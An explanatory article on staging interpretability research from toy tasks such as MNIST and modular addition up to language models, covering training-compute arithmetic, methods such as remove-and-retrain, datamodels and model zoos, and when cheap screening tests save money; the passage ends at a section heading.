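# Staging interpretability research from simple tasks to harder ones when training is expensive

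## Interpretability, training runs and the order of experiments

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A neural network does simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, which range from thousands in the smallest networks to hundreds of billions in large ones. Engineers choose the procedure that sets the weights, but they do not design the resulting computation. Methods for recovering that computation are hard to check, and large networks are expensive to train. Researchers therefore often try a new method on a small network with an easy task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and move on to language models once it works there. Each level of task and model size is a *stage*. A *pass test* is a result, fixed in advance, that the method must achieve before researchers try it at the next stage.

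Two networks can behave identically on a test and still compute their answers differently, one by a rule that carries over to new inputs and the other by a brittle shortcut (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that difference inside the network. They split the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the proposal and revise it if it fails. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) consider a network's decisions understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

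### How a small network adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines one such question, how a very small network does modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers below 113 and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in the input, and blocks of neurons then transform the information at each position. The team trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. At first it memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call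 grokking. A list of memorised sums could not produce that accuracy, so by then the weights had to contain a more general method.

What they contained was rotation. The network converts each number into an angle on a circle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. For a whole-number frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The later parts of the network combine the two inputs using a school identity,

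cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and its counterpart for the sine. The result is the angle of the sum, and because a circle closes on itself, the remainder needs no separate step. Each candidate answer c then receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum only at the correct remainder. On a single circle some wrong candidates score almost as well as the right one. The network gets round this by adding the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, whose waves reinforce one another at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to adding numbers on a clock.

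A periodic pattern in the weights would have been suggestive at best, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing frequencies. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network uses the rotations, and few explanations of larger networks have evidence this complete.

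A network like this is a *toy model*, one made small or artificial so that researchers can study it completely or know its correct explanation. Researchers may be able to study a network completely without knowing its explanation in advance. Nanda and colleagues knew what function their network should compute, but they had to discover the mechanism. Strictly, a *known answer* is a mechanism that the researcher built in or proved, so that an explanation can be checked against it. Modular arithmetic is still used as a testbed, and researchers can still misinterpret the networks trained on it. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a dense jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analysts' choice of a Fourier transform suited to addition. The transform suited to multiplication reveals a sparse, readable structure in the same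 kind of one-layer network, which uses logarithms to reduce multiplication to addition.

### Digits and next words

Classification means assigning each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The best-known example is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and ten classes, one for each digit. The network takes in each image as 784 brightness values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Training repeatedly compares the scores with the correct label and slightly adjusts the weights.

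MNIST became the usual first experiment mainly because models train on it quickly. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) compares it to the fruit fly, which geneticists favour because a generation takes days and costs next to nothing. A strong digit classifier needs a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute of training, so a researcher can test an idea, find the mistake and try again many times in an afternoon. Precedent is another reason, since convolutional networks (the standard design for images for many years) and the widely used training algorithm Adam both began as MNIST experiments. Errors are also easy to count because every image has one agreed label. Researchers disagree, however, about whether MNIST is a good first task for interpretability.

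Next-token prediction is formally a classification task too. A language model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines models including Llama 3.1 8B, which treats each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the label is the token that actually followed. But the vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of entries, and many continuations of a sentence are reasonable. Good prediction also draws on spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, all handled by one set of weights. A researcher studying a language model must therefore first choose a behaviour to explain, whereas a digit classifier's whole task can be described in one sentence.

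### Training runs, subject models and explainers

A *training run* fits a network's weights to data once, from random starting values to the finished model. The *seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a run, so the same recipe with different seeds gives different models. Those models may behave alike but differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that across seeds of Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights, the ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the most important attention heads were in different layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) says that earlier researchers found that changing other training settings led to different mechanisms, even for modular addition. Anyone who wants to claim that networks in general solve a task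 in a certain way therefore needs several runs, which makes training more expensive.

The *subject model* is the network under study, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls the target model. Many methods also involve an *explainer*, a second model or decomposition that researchers fit to the subject model to describe it. A sparse autoencoder is an explainer for activations, the numbers that pass through a layer on a given input. It rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts, only a few of which are needed on any input. Training an explainer takes compute beyond what was used to train the subject model, but a researcher who downloads a finished subject model has to train only the explainer.

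A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that reads the sequence A B C A B and predicts C. One attention head marks each position with the token that came before it, and a head in a later layer uses those marks to find the token that followed the earlier B.

A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something, such as text in Hebrew. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and it is the main reason for fitting sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of them easier to interpret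 than the neurons. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because neurons can respond to several things for other reasons.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes matching the model's internal steps from the weaker requirement of matching its outputs. Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the computation outside it and checking how much of the behaviour survives, but this score can be wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), controlled edits produced pairs of equally sized circuits in which the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well. Researchers can catch such mistakes when they already know the correct mechanism. In a large language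 model they usually have nothing to compare the score with, which is a reason to start small regardless of the cost of training.

### The sequence of stages

The usual sequence has four stages. A method may skip one or stay at another for years, and the boundaries are loose.

| Stage | Task | Example | Subject model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits or an algorithmic task | Name the digit; add modulo 113 | Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer for addition |
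| Small transformer | Predict the next token, with very few layers | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer for text |
| Small language model | Predict the next token in varied text | Bushnaq and colleagues | Four layers, 67 million weights |
| Large language model | The same, with a wide range of abilities | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Three models of 6 to 8 billion weights |

The models in the last row are large only by comparison with the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark call them mid-sized.

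Task difficulty and model size both increase down the table, but they can be varied separately. *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models* describes an experiment that changed only difficulty. Its networks all had about 120,000 weights, while the task went from telling 0 from 1, to telling apart 0, 1 and 2, and so on up to all ten digits. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, varied only size, comparing Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights that had all trained on the same text. Other studies paired a hard task with a small model, or an easy task with a large one. Bricken and colleagues studied the prediction of ordinary text in a model far too small to do it well. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave sums of two numbers below 100 to models with billions of weights, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent of them right.

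The distinction matters most when a method fails, for example when it works on an MNIST classifier but breaks on a language model. The cause might be the number of weights, which can make the explainer require too much compute or make its fitting unstable. It might also be the task, which involves many skills that no longer separate into clear parts. If both change at once, the researcher can't tell which caused the failure. With language models, the task a researcher examines also differs from the task the model was trained on. Llama, for example, acquired whatever it does with sums while learning to predict text, not through training specifically on addition, and the mechanism shares its weights with everything else the model can do.

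### Two uses of a small result

One reason to run a small experiment is to decide which large one to run. *omniscaling to mnist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by an AI safety researcher, describes a project on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. The team suspected that the removal would last if a randomly initialised network learned to imitate the treated one. Testing this properly meant training language models from scratch, which was slow, so two members tried it on digit classifiers first. The quick positive results gave the team confidence to continue, and the language-model experiments later gave essentially the same result. If the language-model results had been different, the digit experiments would have led the team to waste some training runs, but they would not have left anyone with a false belief about language models.

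The same essay also describes a small experiment used as evidence. It comes from its author's work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. GPT-4, for instance, acquired a preference for a particular animal from training on sequences of ordinary numbers. After finding the effect in language models, the researchers turned to MNIST to test whether it was a quirk of those models or a general property of neural networks. They got digit classifiers to show it too, which means the effect does not depend on language, though the experiment does not measure how strong it is in any commercial system.

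In these uses, the value of staging depends on when a cheap experiment helps a researcher choose an expensive one, and when it is evidence about a large model. To help with the choice, success at the small stage only has to make success at the large stage more likely, often enough to save money. To treat the result as evidence about a large model, the researcher needs a reason to think that the large model has the same structure as the small one.

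Kantamneni and Tegmark took the clock algorithm for addition from one-layer networks as a hypothesis about GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, but they needed experiments on GPT-J itself to test it. They found that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix, a line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that its later layers build the helix for a + b from those for a and b. When they replaced the model's activations with the fitted helix, most of the activations' effect on the answer remained. GPT-J uses rotation as the one-layer networks do, but at different frequencies, since its circles fit the decimal system and theirs do not. On three other numerical tasks, the helix did worse than a generic compression of the activations. There is also a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics held in specific neurons.

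Trott argues that the field has no settled principles for extrapolating from one language model to others, or even for what would make a representative sample of models. He tested this on a very simple component, the attention head that looks back at the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes with nine seeds each. These heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, somewhat earlier in the larger ones. Their position in the network varied considerably more, so a researcher who had studied one of these models could have predicted when the heads would appear in another much better than where they would appear.

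## What a training run costs and which studies need many of them

Trott's comparison rested on 36 trained models. Whether a researcher can produce a set like that depends on the price of one run, which is easy to estimate in advance. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, and the usual formula is

C = 6ND,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training examples, or of tokens for a language model. An example counts every time the network sees it, so ten passes through a dataset make D ten times the size of the dataset.

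Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the formula for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a network multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. With N weights, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many because it calculates how the error depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token. This leaves out the token embeddings and the work of comparing positions in the text. The comparisons add little computation unless the text is very long compared with the width of the layers. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict how performance grows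 with scale, keeps the factor of 6 and adds terms for attention and the vocabulary.

Take a digit classifier that connects the 784 brightness values of an MNIST image to 128 neurons, and those neurons to ten scores. It has 101,770 weights. Ten passes through the 60,000 training images make 600,000 examples, so

C = 6 × 101,770 × 600,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

For a language model with 8 billion weights and 1.2 trillion training tokens,

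C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² FLOP.

Training the language model takes about 160 billion times as much arithmetic. It has about 79,000 times as many weights and trains on two million times as many examples, and the two ratios multiply. Its figures are those of Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

The formula is accurate enough for planning but not exact. For a slightly higher count of 1.35 trillion tokens, Madsen and colleagues put their compute at 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, while 6ND gives 6.5 × 10²². The formula fits convolutional networks less well, because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) puts ResNets, a widely used family of image networks, at 1,111 FLOP per weight, so the formula can underestimate their compute by a factor of a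 hundred or more.

### What the arithmetic costs in practice

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900. The run took 22,514 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards, priced at rental rates. By the same accounting, they estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B would cost $719,000 and that Llama-3.2-3B cost over $1.5 million. Training costs for models of similar size can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on the hardware, numerical precision and amount of text.

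Smaller language models are cheaper still. Andrej Karpathy's open training code, nanochat, produces a model about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In January 2026, Karpathy put the cost at about $73, down from roughly $43,000 for the original (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now gives a cost of $48 for about two hours on eight H100 GPUs. The two models are compared by their average score over 22 tests, so they may differ internally. Training on a toy task can cost even less. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) reports training a model on Sudoku puzzles for less than $2.

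For very small networks, though, counting FLOP greatly underestimates training time. Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older data-centre GPU, which works out at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU. At that rate the digit classifier would train in four milliseconds, but it actually takes seconds, or up to a minute. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, and a small network has too few to use that capacity. Each operation the program sends to the GPU also adds a delay of a few microseconds. If the classifier trains on 100 images at a time, it needs 6,000 updates. The arithmetic in each update would take less than a microsecond at full speed, much less than the time needed to send the GPU the dozen or so operations involved.

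Researchers can recover much of the lost time by training many small networks together, stacking their weights into large arrays so that one operation updates every network at once. One researcher's public notebook trains 256 MNIST classifiers for ten passes each in 15 seconds on a single A100, or about 0.06 seconds per network. Even this reaches only around 6 per cent of the speed that Steerling-8B reached, if the networks are the size of the one above. The researcher warns that parallel code can slow down anyone still changing the details of an implementation. This method also does little for a language model with billions of weights, whose arrays already keep the GPU busy.

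### From one run to a whole study

The compute bill for a study is the number of runs times the price of a run, and

runs = settings × seeds × controls.

Settings are the versions of the training recipe being compared, such as different network widths. Controls are the conditions each setting needs, so a network trained with a new method and a matching one trained without it count as two. A study with four widths, five seeds and two conditions needs 40 runs.

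| Subject model | One run | 40 runs | 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, in parallel batches of 256 | 0.06 seconds on an A100 | Under 15 seconds | About 5 hours |
| GPT-2-grade model | $48 | $1,920 | $14.4 million |
| Puro-2B | $6,900 | $276,000 | $2.1 billion |
| Steerling-8B | 161,000 GPU-hours | 6.4 million GPU-hours | 48 billion GPU-hours |

The 300,000 in the last column is the number of networks that one study of image classifiers trained for a single experiment. The middle column matters more often. A researcher with $7,000 can train one Puro-2B or about 145 GPT-2-grade models, and only the second option lets them train with different seeds and run controls.

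Studies that compare variants of late training can pay for the early training once and reuse it. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B in two phases and compared several versions of the second, all starting from the end of the same first phase. The first phase cost $1,840, and the cheaper of the two second phases they priced cost $2,530. This design can't show how much the results depend on the seed, because every version shares the same first phase.

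Many interpretability studies need no training runs. Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed finished models, as did Trott, who used 36 Pythia models that were already public. Most of the compute in such studies goes to forward passes, which take 2N FLOPs per token.

Fitting an explainer such as a sparse autoencoder usually adds one training run per layer. The subject model runs forward passes to produce activations, and the formula applies to the explainer, using the explainer's own number of weights. Covering every layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 explainers, and each additional dictionary size or seed takes another 32.

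Studying training itself is more expensive because every variant is a new subject model. To test whether a penalty during training makes a network easier to interpret, researchers have to train the network with and without it. That takes seconds on digits, but for a model like Steerling-8B each answer requires another full training run.

The studies that need the most training runs treat each trained network as a single data point. They require between a hundred and several million networks, so at current prices they are limited to small ones. Three such designs illustrate what researchers can learn from the extra runs.

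### Removing pixels and retraining

Feature-attribution methods score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the network's answer. One way to test these scores is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall only because the network wasn't trained on images with large parts blanked out.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a standard image network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was right on 76.68 per cent of intact images. Blanking 90 per cent of the pixels at random cut its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained from scratch on images blanked in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than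 from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), requires training new networks for every attribution method it evaluates. The researcher uses the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images from random starting weights. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the method identified the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at all five percentages on three datasets, with five runs each. That required 18 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 1,350 networks, not counting those trained on intact images.

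The team first tried the test on a problem with a known answer. They used artificial data with 16 input features, only four of which carried any information about the label, and deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed the top-ranked features without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove. This check used a simple linear model and needed very little compute, so the team could show that retraining was necessary before starting the expensive runs on ImageNet.

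In the large experiment, three widely used methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Classic SmoothGrad, which also averages 15 estimates, did worse than a single estimate.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used ROAR to compare eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which required 120 retrainings. That was too many for ImageNet, so it ran the test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 for this reason. The smaller dataset reproduced part of the ImageNet finding, as Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation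 again did badly, with no fall in accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

It also found a reason to doubt the test. Two methods that produce blurry maps scored slightly better than the paper's own, sharper method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers blurred their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which has a 2026 workshop version, finds a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, retraining is also limited because the new network is not the one whose decisions the method explained. If several pixels carry the same information, the new network can also rely on whichever ones remain.

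Newer methods need fewer training runs. ROAD, a variant, fills in the missing pixels from their surroundings and skips the retraining, though *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blur bias there as well. Another option is to train the subject model from the start on inputs with parts hidden, as Madsen and colleagues did with text. Because the training data included masked words, a researcher can later remove words from the model's input without making that input unfamiliar. This takes one run instead of hundreds, but it only helps with models trained this way.

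### Datamodels

ROAR varies the pixels. A datamodel varies the training examples, to find out which of them a prediction depends on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, start from a single target image x and ask what a network would do with x if it had trained on only some of the available examples. They pick a random subset S′ of the training set, train a network on it and record the margin on x, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. After many repetitions they fit a linear formula,

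predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ_d s_d,

where s_i is 1 if training example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The coefficient θ_i estimates how much example i helps or harms the prediction on x. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on relatively few examples.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each formula has 50,000 coefficients. The method needs so many runs because each trained network supplies only one equation for fitting those coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set, 600,000 on three-quarters of it, 750,000 on a fifth and 1.5 million on a tenth. A second dataset of satellite images brought the total to about four million. Reusing the networks made this practical. The same pool serves every target image, so the team got formulas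 for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test, from one set of runs.

The other saving came from fast training code. Training a network to 90 per cent accuracy took 17 seconds on one A100, so a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day. The 300,000 networks therefore needed about 1,400 GPU-hours, or a little over a week on that machine. That is less than one per cent of the A100 time used for the single run of Steerling-8B.

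The formulas' predictions correlated with the average margins of newly trained networks at above 0.99. For half of the test images, Ilyas and colleagues could make networks misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, 0.4 per cent of the set. When they mislabelled chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough. The coefficients also revealed test images with near-copies in the training set, which inflate test scores. Because the fitting averages over many networks with different seeds, these results describe a training recipe, and researchers can't use a datamodel to identify which circuit a particular network uses.

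Judging by the last column of the table, nobody can repeat this with large language models. The usual substitute is an influence function, which uses the gradients of one trained model to estimate how its output would change if an example had been left out of training. For CIFAR-10, a new study of the same training recipe may need no training, because Ilyas and colleagues released the fitted datamodels and the predictions of all four million networks.

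### Networks that read other networks' weights

A researcher might want to learn something about a network from its weights alone, such as whether it has picked up a bias. One approach is to train a second model to predict this. Each training example is a whole network labeled with the property in question, so the second model needs a large population of trained networks, called a model zoo.

Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, published 27 zoos containing 50,360 networks trained on eight image datasets. Some zoos vary only the random seed, with 1,000 seeds each. Others combine different initial weight distributions, activation functions, training algorithms and similar choices. For MNIST, the full grid has 256 combinations with ten seeds each, or 2,560 runs. Most of the networks are tiny, with about 2,500 to 11,000 weights. Training the zoos took around 30,000 CPU-hours,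 an average of a little over half an hour per network.

As a first benchmark, Schürholt and colleagues used simple linear models to predict a network's accuracy and training settings from its weights. The results depended heavily on how they chose the seeds. In one set of MNIST zoos, every combination of settings used the same ten seeds, and a linear model given the raw weights correctly identified the distribution that an unseen network's starting weights came from 94 per cent of the time. With fresh seeds for every network, that fell to 43 per cent. Networks that share a seed and a starting distribution begin from identical weights, and the linear model had learned to recognise those starting weights. Its predictions of accuracy also became much worse with fresh seeds, and were less accurate than always guessing the average. Linear models given a few summary statistics for each layer, such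 as how spread out its weights are, gave similar results with either choice of seeds.

Without the second kind of zoo as a control, the raw-weight reader would have looked impressive. The control takes another 2,560 training runs, which is feasible for networks this small but not for language models with billions of weights.

The subject models are also weak. In the zoos with varied settings, the MNIST networks averaged about 80 per cent accuracy and the smallest CIFAR-10 networks about 35 per cent, so a property that is easy to read from their weights may not be easy to read from those of a competent network. Three of the zoos contain larger networks, with about 11 million weights each, but that was too many to use as inputs even for a linear model, so only the summary statistics could be used.

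Reusing a published zoo requires no new training. Researchers can also get more out of each run by saving the network as it trains. Schürholt and colleagues collected over 3.8 million saved states from 50,360 networks, including states from the pruned copies they made of each network. States from one run resemble each other, so the team kept each run's states together when splitting the data for training and testing. For language models, the practical way to build a population is to briefly retrain many copies of one finished model, or attach a small set of extra weights to each copy. But these copies all share a starting point, so a model that learns to read them may fail on a network with a different starting point, as the raw-weight reader did on MNIST.

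## Why start with the simplest task, and when to move to a harder one

A study that needs thousands of training runs has to use small networks. Many researchers who could afford a language model start small anyway, because they get an answer sooner. Greydanus built a synthetic dataset, MNIST-1D, with examples a twentieth the size of an MNIST image. It took 25 minutes of computing on MNIST-1D to reproduce double descent, an effect in which adding weights or data can temporarily make a network less accurate. A study of why some heavily pruned networks still train well took a researcher two days.

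A small task also gives the researcher control over the data. MNIST is a fixed collection of images, whereas a short program generates the MNIST-1D examples, so a researcher can change the noise, the resolution or the position of the pattern and keep everything else the same. If a method stops working when only the noise has increased, the researcher knows that the noise is the cause. Researchers can rarely change one property of ordinary text without changing others.

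Simple tasks also let researchers check a method against a known answer, which large models seldom provide. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on toy models in neuroscience, uses the example of lesioning, where a researcher silences part of a network and watches what changes. A network with a single hidden neuron was enough to show that silencing one neuron or one connection at a time gives a false picture of how the network works. There is little reason to expect a method that fails on such a small network to work on a large one. The researchers developed a method that silences combinations of parts, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion weights. *the pea the mouse and the llm* makes a similar case for Boolean formulas and modular arithmetic, where the researcher knows the target computation.

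Researchers can also train small networks enough times to distinguish a method's effect from luck. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than the improvement a researcher is looking for, and only further runs will show whether they do.

### The omniscaling argument

*omniscaling to mnist* makes the strongest recent case for starting small. It proposes that researchers test any clever-sounding machine learning idea by first asking whether it could apply to MNIST. Under its rule, they drop the idea if it couldn't, or if the experiment fails. If the experiment works, the idea might be good, and they move on to more realistic tests. The name comes from the premise that good ideas "omniscale", meaning they work at every model size, in every domain and under every kind of training.

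The argument for starting with the simplest task is partly that it is faster and partly that future AI systems may differ a great deal from today's language models. A method developed only on language models may depend on an accidental feature of them, but one that also works on digit classifiers is less likely to. According to the essay, the rule should therefore be most useful if powerful AI comes from a new kind of system, and least useful if it comes from larger versions of current ones.

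The essay cites well-known techniques that MNIST experiments helped establish and three of its author's own projects. One of these is gradient routing, a training method that got its first positive result on MNIST within hours of being thought of. These successes are weak evidence that MNIST filters ideas well, because the list leaves out good ideas that failed on MNIST and were then dropped, as well as ideas that worked on MNIST but led nowhere. The essay partly acknowledges this, noting that some celebrated small-scale results now look irrelevant to language models.

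The author also says that the rule's premise is false, because a method can fail on MNIST digits and still work on text. An effective learning system exploits the structure of its domain. Language is sparse, discrete, varied and available in enormous quantities, and a method may rely on this structure, which MNIST lacks. Some properties, such as a model's ability to report on its own internal states, may appear only in large systems. A researcher who wants to understand one particular language model, or how AI systems write code, has no small substitute. The author keeps the rule anyway, as a matter of research taste, and allows other simple datasets in place of MNIST, such as collections of very simple stories for work on language. One reader replied that MNIST is too easy to be a good first test of anything.

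The author's own use of the rule shows how it can lead a researcher to reject a project too early. In 2022 the author considered trying to explain a network's whole behaviour by reverse engineering its operations from the ground up, and asked whether this would work on MNIST. The author decided it would not, because a small digit classifier might predict accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying. The author assumed the same was true of language models and never took up the project. A year later Nanda and colleagues published the rotation algorithm they had recovered from a network that does modular addition. If the author had chosen that as the test task, the answer could have been yes.

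### When screening saves money

A rule based on a false premise can still be worth following if it saves more than it loses. In a made-up example, a team has 100 ideas, 5 of which would work on a large model. A small test takes 1 unit of compute, while a large test takes 100 and always gives the right answer.

Suppose a team has 100 ideas, 5 of them good, and that a large test takes 100 units and a small test takes 1. Running the large test on every idea takes 10,000 units and finds all 5 good ones, at 2,000 units each. Now suppose the team runs the small test first, and it passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Four good ideas and 19 bad ones then go on to the large test. The small tests take 100 units and the large tests take 2,300, so the team uses 2,400 units to find 4 good ideas, or 600 each.

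If the small test passes 20 per cent of good and bad ideas alike, it works no better than choosing at random. One good idea and 19 bad ones pass, and the single success takes 2,100 units, slightly more than with no screening.

| Price of a large test | Small test | Large tests run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | Passes 80% of good, 20% of bad | 23 | 2,400 | 4 | 600 |
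| 100 | Passes 20% of both | 20 | 2,100 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 2 | None | 100 | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | Passes 80% of good, 20% of bad | 23 | 146 | 4 | 36.5 |

In the last two rows, the large test is cheap. The small test is as informative as before, but it saves less than a tenth of the cost per success, and the team still loses a good idea.

A general condition covers all of these cases. Let p be the share of ideas that are good, a the share of good ideas that pass the small test, f the share of bad ideas that pass it, and s and L the prices of a small and a large test. Without screening, a success costs L/p on average. With screening, each idea costs s plus L times its chance of passing, and yields a success with probability pa. Screening is cheaper when

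s/L < (1 − p)(a − f).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the small test must cost less than 57 per cent of what the large one costs. If good and bad ideas pass equally often, the right-hand side is zero and no small test can meet the condition.

Staging is therefore worthwhile when large runs are expensive and the small test is informative. Methods that require training a new language model easily meet the first condition, since even a $48 language model costs far more than a hundred times as much to train as a digit classifier. The condition is harder to meet when the large model already exists and anyone can download it.

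It is harder to know how informative a small test is. If the test passes a bad idea, researchers can find out when they try the idea on a harder task. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function, the curve that each neuron applies to its total input. It clearly beat the standard ones there, but its final test loss was only middling in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Researchers usually don't find out that a small test has rejected a good idea, because they seldom spend a large run on something that has just failed a small one. In the example, finding the one lost idea would require testing all 77 rejected ideas at scale. That would cost 7,700 units, more than three times as much as the whole screened programme. A team that needs one exceptional idea more than a low average cost may reasonably give some rejected ideas a second chance.

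### Deciding what counts as working

A small test can separate promising ideas from unpromising ones only if the team has decided beforehand what counts as a pass. Greydanus holds that researchers should scale something up only once they have isolated and understood the mechanism behind it. That standard would hold back many methods that work for reasons nobody yet understands. A less demanding test can still be strict. For an interpretability method, it should check that the method recovers a known answer, beats simple baselines, fails on a randomised network, and succeeds across seeds.

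Comparing the method's output with the known answer is the most direct check. "Recovery" needs a numerical criterion, for example that the method ranks all four informative features of Hooker and colleagues' artificial data above the twelve useless ones. With a vaguer standard, researchers could decide afterwards that three out of four was close enough.

A baseline is a crude alternative that the method has to beat, and the most revealing ones ignore the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used an edge detector as a baseline, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network, based on the feature-attribution scores that ROAR tests. The edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps. Someone who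 sees a bird's outline highlighted will readily believe that the network looked at the bird, but the edge detector highlights the same outline.

Digits make this mistake easier to make. Several attribution methods multiply each pixel's brightness by a measure of the network's sensitivity to it. Background pixels in MNIST images have brightness zero, so their product is zero whatever the network has learned. The digit stands out on the map even if the sensitivities are random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the image dominated such products, especially for sparse images such as MNIST digits.

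#### Running the method on a network that has learned nothing

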